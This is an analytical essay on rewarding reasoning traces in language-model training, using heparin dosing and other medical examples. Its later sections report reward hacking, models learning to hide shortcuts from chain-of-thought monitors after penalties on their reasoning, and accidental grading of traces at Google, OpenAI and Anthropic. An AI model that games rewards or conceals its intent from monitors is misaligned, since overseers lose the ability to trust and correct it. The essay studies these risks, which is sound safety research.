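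The researchers gave credit for intermediate answers only if the final answer was right, the format was valid, and accuracy on the current batch was improving. These conditions keep the model from collecting easy partial credit without solving the full question. They also remove the signal from failed attempts, which VeriGate was built to supply. The model's accuracy rose by up to 19.3%, and the time to its first useful piece of an answer fell by more than 80% on average.

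Medical calculations would suit this method. If a question specifies a first heparin dose of 80 units per kilogram and then 18 units per kilogram per hour, a 68 kg patient needs 5,440 units followed by 1,224 units per hour. A program can check both numbers separately, and a policy that gets only one right could receive partial credit if the conditions were relaxed. The program cannot check the decision to use heparin unless someone has supplied that answer too. It also doesn't score the reasoning between the answers, so a right number reached by a wrong method still gets full credit.

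## Rewarding reasoning for its effect on the answer

Some rewards measure only how much a reasoning trace helps the model produce a known answer. They don't need a reference trace, so the model can use any wording or method. But a false trace can earn the full reward if it leads to the right answer.

### The probability of the reference answer

After the policy writes a trace and an answer, software replaces the answer with the reference answer. It then runs the model once over the whole text to get the probability of each token in the reference answer. Suppose the reference answer is "heparin". A trace about a recent clot that needs a fast-acting drug and a trace about an acute thrombosis might both raise the probability of "heparin" to 0.9. Both would then get the same reward, even if they shared hardly any words.

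*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind called VeriFree. Its reward is the probability of the whole reference answer, the product of its token probabilities. If only one string counts as correct, this equals the average outcome reward the trace would earn over many sampled answers. A trace after which the model answers correctly 70% of the time always gets 0.7, while an outcome reward would give it 1 or 0 depending on the sampled answer. Removing this randomness makes the training updates less noisy.

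VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference answer after its own trace, and weights this part of the update by the reward. Two earlier methods gave it full weight regardless of the trace. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the answer is 6. The earlier methods would still train the model to write 6 after that trace, which could teach it to ignore its own reasoning. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.02 after this trace, VeriFree applies only 2% of the weight that the earlier methods would.

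On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, VeriFree raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate model that judged the answers raised it to 65.9%. But on the test's health questions, VeriFree did slightly worse than training with the judge at all three model sizes, for example 59.2% against 62.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Why the choice of average matters

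The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003. VeriFree's training data therefore contained only answers of fewer than seven tokens. Later methods average the probabilities instead of multiplying them.

Suppose the reference answer is "start intravenous heparin", each word is one token, and the probabilities after a trace are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The model assigns high probability to starting some intravenous drug, but little to that drug being heparin. The arithmetic mean is still 0.60, while the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is 0.20. A better trace might raise the probability of "heparin" to 0.2 and lower the other two to 0.8. The arithmetic mean would remain 0.60, but the geometric mean would rise to 0.50.

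Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, nevertheless chose the arithmetic mean because they consider the product oversensitive to small variations such as synonyms. They compare the token probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) with (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The product is five times as high for the second set, while the arithmetic mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. This is a good argument if the first token is one of several equally good words, but not if it is the name of the drug, and neither average distinguishes the two cases.

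Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, tested the geometric mean and a weighted sum that gives more weight to tokens the model finds improbable without a trace. In one version, each token's weight is the negative logarithm of its probability without a trace. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 for the three words, the weights would be 0.11, 0.11 and 4.61, so the drug name would carry 96% of the total.

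They argue that a single token with a probability near zero collapses the geometric mean. That is true of a three-token answer, but their reference answers averaged 416 tokens. If every token in an answer of that length has a probability of 0.9 and the drug name's probability then falls to 0.01, the geometric mean falls by only about 1%. Under the weighted sum, the drug name would carry about 10% of the weight. But the weights depend on how surprising a word is, not on its medical importance, so an unusual opening phrase could count as much as the drug name.

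### Results on short and long answers

*RLPR* raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6. Training with rule-based answer checks reached 52.6, and VeriFree reached 49.4. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the product lowered the score on TheoremQA, a science test, from 55.4 to 33.5, below the untrained model's 41.4.

Yu and colleagues also had people mark responses to 100 questions as right or wrong. On general questions, their reward ranked right responses above wrong ones more reliably than either the rules or a trained verifier. This result supports using the reward to measure whether the model reaches the right answer, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was sound.

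Wang and colleagues compared the different averages on 200,000 ordinary question-and-answer examples, using their own versions of VeriFree and RLPR. The table shows the mean score across nine benchmarks. For the two Llama models, the means printed in the paper are about two points higher than those calculated from its individual scores, but the ranking is the same.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
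|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.5 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Product (VeriFree) | 33.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Arithmetic mean (RLPR) | 33.6 | 43.7 | 48.8 |
| Geometric mean | 35.4 | 47.0 | 53.0 |
| Weighted by negative logarithm | 38.2 | 46.3 | 54.5 |

The paper presents the method as a way to learn reasoning from data that no program can check. But about 36% of the training examples came from mathematics collections. Nearly half of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain over supervised fine-tuning came from GSM8K, where its score rose from 29 to 76. Its scores on two tests of factual questions rose by less than one point each.

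The traces of both Llama models became short and repetitive with the arithmetic mean but stayed long with the geometric mean and the weighted sums. Wang and colleagues suspect that the arithmetic mean rewards trivial traces, since most tokens in a long answer are easy to predict anyway.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that the average explains this. One of the rewards it tested was the average log-probability of the reference tokens. This is the logarithm of the geometric mean of their probabilities, so it ranks the traces for a question in the same order as the geometric mean does. Yet when two 3-billion-parameter models were trained with this reward on long proofs and general instructions, the average trace shrank to between 9 and 14 tokens. The models then predicted the reference answers about as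 well as models fine-tuned without any reasoning.

They found that shorter traces were associated with higher answer probabilities even before training, which would push the policy toward shorter traces. Penalizing short traces preserved the reasoning but made the predictions worse. Wang and colleagues' method, Native Reasoning Training, gives no reward to traces that do worse than an empty one, which might protect longer traces. But Wang and colleagues' arithmetic-mean runs used the same rule and still collapsed. The two studies also used different starting models and data, so the cause remains unclear.

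On short mathematics answers, by contrast, all the likelihood rewards worked. In the comparison by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B scored 56–57% on a standard test with each of them, and 56% with an outcome reward. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability of the reference answer because a right-or-wrong reward is sparse, which is also why others reward the trace.

### One correct string

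The wording of the answer also matters, because the reward depends on a single reference string. If the reference is "8/5", a trace that leads the model to write "1.6" earns little, even though the two are equal. Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to their mathematics data, and accuracy improved slightly. Medical synonyms cause the same problem here as in MRPO's answer score.

An example from Wang and colleagues may show the same effect. The question is when Louis Braille died, and the reference answer is "Solution: 1852". A fine-tuned model that wrote no trace gave this answer a probability of 0.31. The model trained with the geometric mean correctly wrote in its trace that Braille died in 1852, but gave the reference answer a probability of only 0.14, perhaps because it was about to write the year without the word "Solution". The two models differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate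 the trace's effect, but writing the correct year in the trace did not guarantee a high score.

The problem grows with longer answers. A 416-token reference answer contains hundreds of choices about phrasing and order, and a trace can earn reward by helping the model predict those choices. A likelihood reward penalizes unusual reasoning only if it leads to an unusual answer, whereas a reward for similarity to a reference trace, such as the ROUGE-L reward for mathematics, penalizes the unusual reasoning itself.

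### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, developed two ways to measure the link between trace and answer. Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's own answer depends on its trace. Software cuts the trace off after each token k, makes the model answer immediately, and records the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. The final probability, after the whole trace, is p_T. Then

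CIR = average over k of D(pₖ, p_T)

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 if they are equal and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms. A CIR near 0 means that the model would have given the same answer without most of the trace.

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether another model can follow the trace without seeing the question. Software first deletes the answer wherever it appears word for word in the trace. GPT-4o-mini then tries to work out the answer from the trace twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if its two answers agree and 0 if they differ. Neither measure depends on whether the answer is right.

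The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17, while accuracy generally improved. On the tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly did slightly better than one trained to reason first. On the others, the model trained to reason first did 18 points better. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder from its instructions, as its entire trace.

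Outcome training did not always have this effect. On the hardest problems in a standard mathematics collection, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Yu and colleagues suggest that models learn to use their traces when they cannot solve the task without them.

A few examples of good reasoning also helped. The researchers chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and fine-tuned the model on traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They then trained it with the outcome reward as before. The approximate values at the end were:

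| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy was about 30% without the examples and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

Adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward worked without any example traces. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also tested a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved.

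However, the added rewards reduced the variety of language. GPT-4o-mini marked whether each trace contained concrete steps, explicit calculations and lexically rich wording. Compared with fine-tuning on the examples, the added rewards produced more traces with steps and calculations but fewer with rich wording. This may not matter for a matrix puzzle, but a medical trace needs words for doubt and for alternative diagnoses, and the study did not test whether the added rewards would reduce those too.

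At the best settings, SR had a weight of 1, the same as a right answer, so a wrong answer with a self-contained trace would earn as much as a right answer without one.

### Stating the answer early

A likelihood reward cannot distinguish between a trace that derives the answer and one that simply states it. If the entire trace is "The answer is heparin", the probability of "heparin" will be close to 1. The policy doesn't see the reference answer, so it must recall the answer or guess it, but a correct guess gets as much reward as a careful derivation.

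Native Reasoning Training and RLPR subtract the score of an empty trace and replace negative results with 0, which can even reward guessing. Suppose the model can't tell which of four options is right and gives each a probability of 0.25. A trace that leaves these probabilities unchanged gets 0. A trace that picks an option at random and raises its probability to 0.97 gets 0.72 when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.18.

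Rewarding the log-probability discourages guessing. If a model guesses one of four equally likely options and gives the other three a probability of 0.01 each, its average reward is −3.46, compared with −1.39 if it stays uncertain. Consistent with this, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that models trained on log-probabilities were much less confident in their wrong mathematics answers than models trained on probabilities or outcomes.

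CIR penalizes an early answer. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens and the answer's probability jumps from 0.25 to 0.95 when the trace states it. CIR is about 0.03 if this happens after 10 tokens and 0.26 if it happens after 90. But 90 tokens of filler followed by the answer would also score 0.26. SR should detect this, because deleting the answer leaves only the filler. SR would miss a synonym, though, such as "myocardial infarction" when the answer is "heart attack".

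### A false trace with the right answer

Yu and colleagues present a mathematics trace as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning after training. The problem is to find the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with area 4.5. The model instead describes it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and calculates its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5, which is also 4.5.

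This trace would get the full outcome reward and probably a high likelihood reward. CIR would probably be high too, because the answer depends on a calculation at the end. Even SR would probably be 1, since anyone can work out ½ × 6 × 1.5 without seeing the question. All four scores measure whether the trace leads to the answer, and this trace does. A good step checker might have noticed that two of the corners lie outside the region.

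Adding CIR or SR to the reward did not prevent such errors. In one trace, the model trained with CIR treats hexadecimal 0x2 as 8 in decimal instead of 2. A medical equivalent would be "Heparin dissolves clots within minutes, so give heparin." Heparin is a suitable drug in the earlier clot example, but it stops clots from growing rather than dissolving them.

Even the strongest models often reach right answers without valid reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, searching or checking a remembered answer instead of deriving it. A judge model flagged 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Depending on the model, it flagged 8.2% to 44.1% of right answers.

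Ren and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds because the judge found only 61% of the shortcuts that experts identified in 300 solutions. But their figures also imply that experts disagreed with about a third of the judge's flags. Where shortcuts are rarer than in that sample, false alarms could outnumber the missed shortcuts.

In chemistry, 60% of the shortcuts consisted of proposing a plausible answer and checking that it fit the evidence, without ruling out alternatives. A medical trace could likewise name a blood clot in the lung and note that it explains the patient's breathlessness, without considering pneumonia. This would still raise the probability of that diagnosis, so a likelihood reward would reinforce the shortcut whenever the diagnosis was right.

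### A sound trace that the model did not need

Suppose the model already gives "heparin" a probability of 0.98 without reasoning. Even a perfect explanation can raise that probability by at most 0.02. If the explanation leaves the probability unchanged, its reward under Native Reasoning Training is 0, the same as for an empty trace or one that makes the answer less likely. CIR would also be close to 0.

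GRPO can then exaggerate tiny differences in reward, as it did with word overlap, and may reinforce the worse explanation. RLPR drops questions on which the rewards barely differ, which should remove many of these cases. Without this filter, its accuracy on two tests fell by 2.9 and 1.4 points.

Giving no reward to an unnecessary trace makes sense if the aim is accuracy, since writing the trace takes time and computing power. But a doctor may still need it to check the recommendation against the patient's record. Of these scores, only SR could reward such a trace, because SR depends on what another model can work out from it. SR would be 1 if the trace named the recent clot, the absence of bleeding risks and the need for a fast-acting drug clearly enough for GPT-4o-mini to arrive at heparin both times.

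## A penalty on written reasoning: Google's 2026 training run

A reward on the reasoning trace can also teach a model to leave things out. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in a training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, the model wrote about shortcuts much less often but took more of them without mentioning them. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

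Researchers disagree about whether to reward traces. Some AI safety researchers want to neither reward nor penalize them, so that they remain evidence of what a model is doing. Many medical researchers reward them, because a doctor has to check the reasoning and needs it to be right. Google's result is a good reason not to penalize admissions of bad behavior, but extending it to rewards for resembling an expert's trace is an inference.

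### What each percentage measures

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon. The shortcuts were reward hacks.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
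| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that happened silently | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is in how often certain terms appeared, not in the number of shortcuts. The last row is a share of the hacks, so the model still mentioned most of them at the end.

Suppose the number of hacks grew by 26%, in line with the features in the solutions. Every 100 hacks at the start would then become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would roughly quadruple, from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would fall by only about 10%, from 89 to 80.

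Something else must therefore explain much of the 61% drop. The model may have described its hacks more briefly or in different words, or it may have stopped writing about shortcuts it considered and rejected. Some of these possibilities are more serious than others. If the model writes "return the expected value directly" instead of "cheat the test", a word count can miss the hack, but an attentive reader would still notice it.

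Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the first run. The comparison is weaker evidence about the cause of the 26% rise in hacking features, because a policy often finds more hacks as training continues, with or without a penalty on its reasoning.

### How a penalty can reward silence

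An invented example shows how this can happen. A policy has to write a program that passes a few tests. Passing earns 1 point, and a grader subtracts 0.5 if the trace admits to a shortcut, such as copying the expected outputs into the program. GRPO turns the rewards of four rollouts into these advantages:

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Real solution, passes | 1 | +0.90 |
| Real attempt, fails | 0 | −1.51 |
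| Shortcut, admitted in the trace | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +0.90 |

Training reinforces the silent shortcut and the real solution equally. If the grader could recognize the shortcut in the program itself, both shortcuts would get 0.5 points and an advantage of 0, and only the real solution would get a positive advantage.

A policy can usually avoid the penalty much more easily by leaving the admission out of its reasoning than by solving the problem properly. Some rollouts happen to omit the admission, and training reinforces them. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had reported the same kind of result in 2025. Models trained against a monitor of their reasoning had learned to hide their intent.

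Models may differ in how easily they learn this. Cheng notes that Gemini models have generally done better than OpenAI's on a benchmark that tests how well models control what appears in their reasoning. A model with more of this control could presumably score well on a reward applied to its reasoning while changing its behavior less.

### The case for leaving traces alone

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. A program that copies the expected outputs may look ordinary, but a monitor can detect the copying if the model's reasoning describes the plan. For this reason, the essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* sets a strict rule that developers should train only on the final output, and never on the reasoning or the method used to inspect it.

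The best argument for the rule is that rewarding how a trace looks makes it less reliable as evidence of what the model did. If nothing in training depends on how the reasoning looks, the model isn't rewarded for hiding a shortcut, so a trace that mentions no shortcut is some evidence that the model didn't take one. After training on the trace, the model may instead have learned to leave the shortcut out, and a reader cannot tell which happened.

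The same problem could arise in medicine. Suppose a model recommends heparin because a note in the patient's file shows that a senior doctor favored it. If training didn't reward the model's written reasoning, that reasoning might mention the note. If training rewarded it for matching an expert's rationale, the model would more likely cite the recent clot and the absence of bleeding risks, even if neither affected the recommendation. A doctor reading this would then take the recommendation as an independent second opinion, although the model had only copied the senior doctor's.

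However, a trace can misrepresent a model's reasoning even when training applies no reward or penalty to the trace itself. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warns of this in its title. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied models trained with rewards that a program can check. They measured monitorability, meaning how faithfully and informatively a trace reflects what happens inside the model. Monitorability sometimes improved during training, but this depended strongly on the training data, and models that performed better were not necessarily more transparent.

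Even the improvements may mean less than they seem to, because Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the trace.

### The case for rewarding traces in medicine

Someone monitoring a model reads its trace to learn what caused its answer, while a doctor deciding whether to give heparin mainly wants to know whether the recommendation fits the patient. The doctor can check the statements "the clot is recent" and "the patient has no bleeding risk" against the patient's record. If both are true, they support giving heparin even if the model would have chosen it without them.

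Training on answers alone does little to make such statements true, and it can also leave the trace hard to read. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages within a single trace, so the company added a reward for keeping to one language when it trained R1.

On this view, not rewarding the trace preserves evidence for a monitor, which can search thousands of confused traces for signs of cheating. A doctor with one patient may be unable to use that evidence, because the doctor needs one explanation that is clear and correct.

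This argument holds only if the reward makes the statements more accurate. Rewards based on word overlap or sentence embeddings may just make them sound more expert, and a false explanation is more likely to persuade a busy doctor if it is fluent than if it is confused. A judge that checks each claim against the patient's record or medical documents, as in *FaithMed*, is much more likely to improve what the doctor reads.

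### Private reasoning and a separate explanation

One compromise is to leave the private reasoning unscored, as Supervised Reinforcement Learning does, and reward a separate explanation written for the doctor. The explanation could then be clear and complete, and anyone investigating a mistake could still read the reasoning.

But the two are hard to separate completely. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that traces can become less informative even when the reward depends only on the output, and identifies two mechanisms:

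- A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too.
- Each token depends on the ones before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely. Training then reinforces that reasoning along with the output.

For example, private reasoning that expresses doubt may be more likely to lead to a hesitant explanation. If the grader rewards confident explanations, GRPO would then discourage doubt in the private reasoning, even though the grader never read it. The paper introduces a mitigation for each of the two mechanisms, so the problem may be partly avoidable.

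Another approach rewards the connection between the trace and the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that carries the relevant information from the prompt to the answer. Like a reward for causal importance, this approach would help someone understand why the model chose heparin, but it would not check whether the trace is true.

### Accidental grading in released models

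OpenAI had a similar accident. In 2026, it found with a new automated system that it had graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear reduction in monitorability, though it does not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI kept its policy against grading reasoning traces because it still expects enough grading pressure to damage them.

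Anthropic made a similar mistake. A technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also assessed OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI had found that graders' access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the scores they gave, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure. The reviewer judged that this removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the accident.

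The remaining concern is that the penalty could have suppressed rare admissions. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. Suppose the model admitted to a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those, and the grader lowered the reward only then. The penalty would affect 15 rollouts in a million (the review gives 150, which seems to be a mistake). In a large enough training run, the model could still learn to omit the admission, and a general measure of monitorability would hardly change. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed concerning statements like this at perhaps 3%.

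OpenAI's result is reassuring about slight and occasional pressure, but most rewards for reasoning apply much more pressure. Using a simple rule, the review estimates that a million rollouts in which the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards would change the reasoning about as much as 100 rollouts in which it accounts for all of the spread. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this rule, but it is only an estimate.

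Near the other extreme, a reward for similarity to a reference trace can account for all the variation in reward within a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. The lack of a measurable effect at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence of how such a reward may affect a model's candor.

### Does the result extend to similarity rewards?

Unlike Google's penalty, which targeted admissions of misconduct, a similarity reward does not single out any statement. It can still lower a trace's score for an honest remark, because a remark that is missing from the reference counts as surplus text. A trace that exactly copies the earlier reference sentence, "The patient should receive heparin because the clot is acute," has a ROUGE-L score of 1.00. If the trace adds "I have not checked the patient's bleeding risk", the score falls to 0.71.

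Dynamic time warping would also penalize the extra sentence, and MRPO's judge would probably mark it invalid, even though it may be the most useful sentence in the trace for a doctor.

The reward can encourage a silent shortcut here, as in the programming example. A policy that guesses the right option and then writes an expert-sounding rationale can get both the outcome reward and the similarity reward, while one that writes that it guessed loses some of the similarity reward.

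The effect could be weaker, for three reasons. A similarity reward scores the whole trace, so omitting one admission may raise the score very little compared with matching the medical facts. If matching the expert's reasoning also helps the model find the right answer, the model may have less need to guess. References can also include doubt, so if the experts wrote "bleeding risk not yet checked" where that was true, the same reward would encourage the model to say so.

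None of the experiments described here measured whether a similarity reward changes how likely a model is to mention a shortcut. Google penalized reasoning about hacks, OpenAI examined graders with access to traces, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* studied rewards on outputs.

Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same medical questions, rewarding one for its answers alone and adding a similarity reward for the other. They could then insert a misleading hint into new questions, such as a note that a colleague suspects pneumonia, and select the cases in which the hint changed the answer. If the model trained with the similarity reward mentioned the hint less often in those cases, the reward would have made its traces less useful as evidence. A third copy, trained on references that openly discuss such hints, would show whether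 better references could prevent this.
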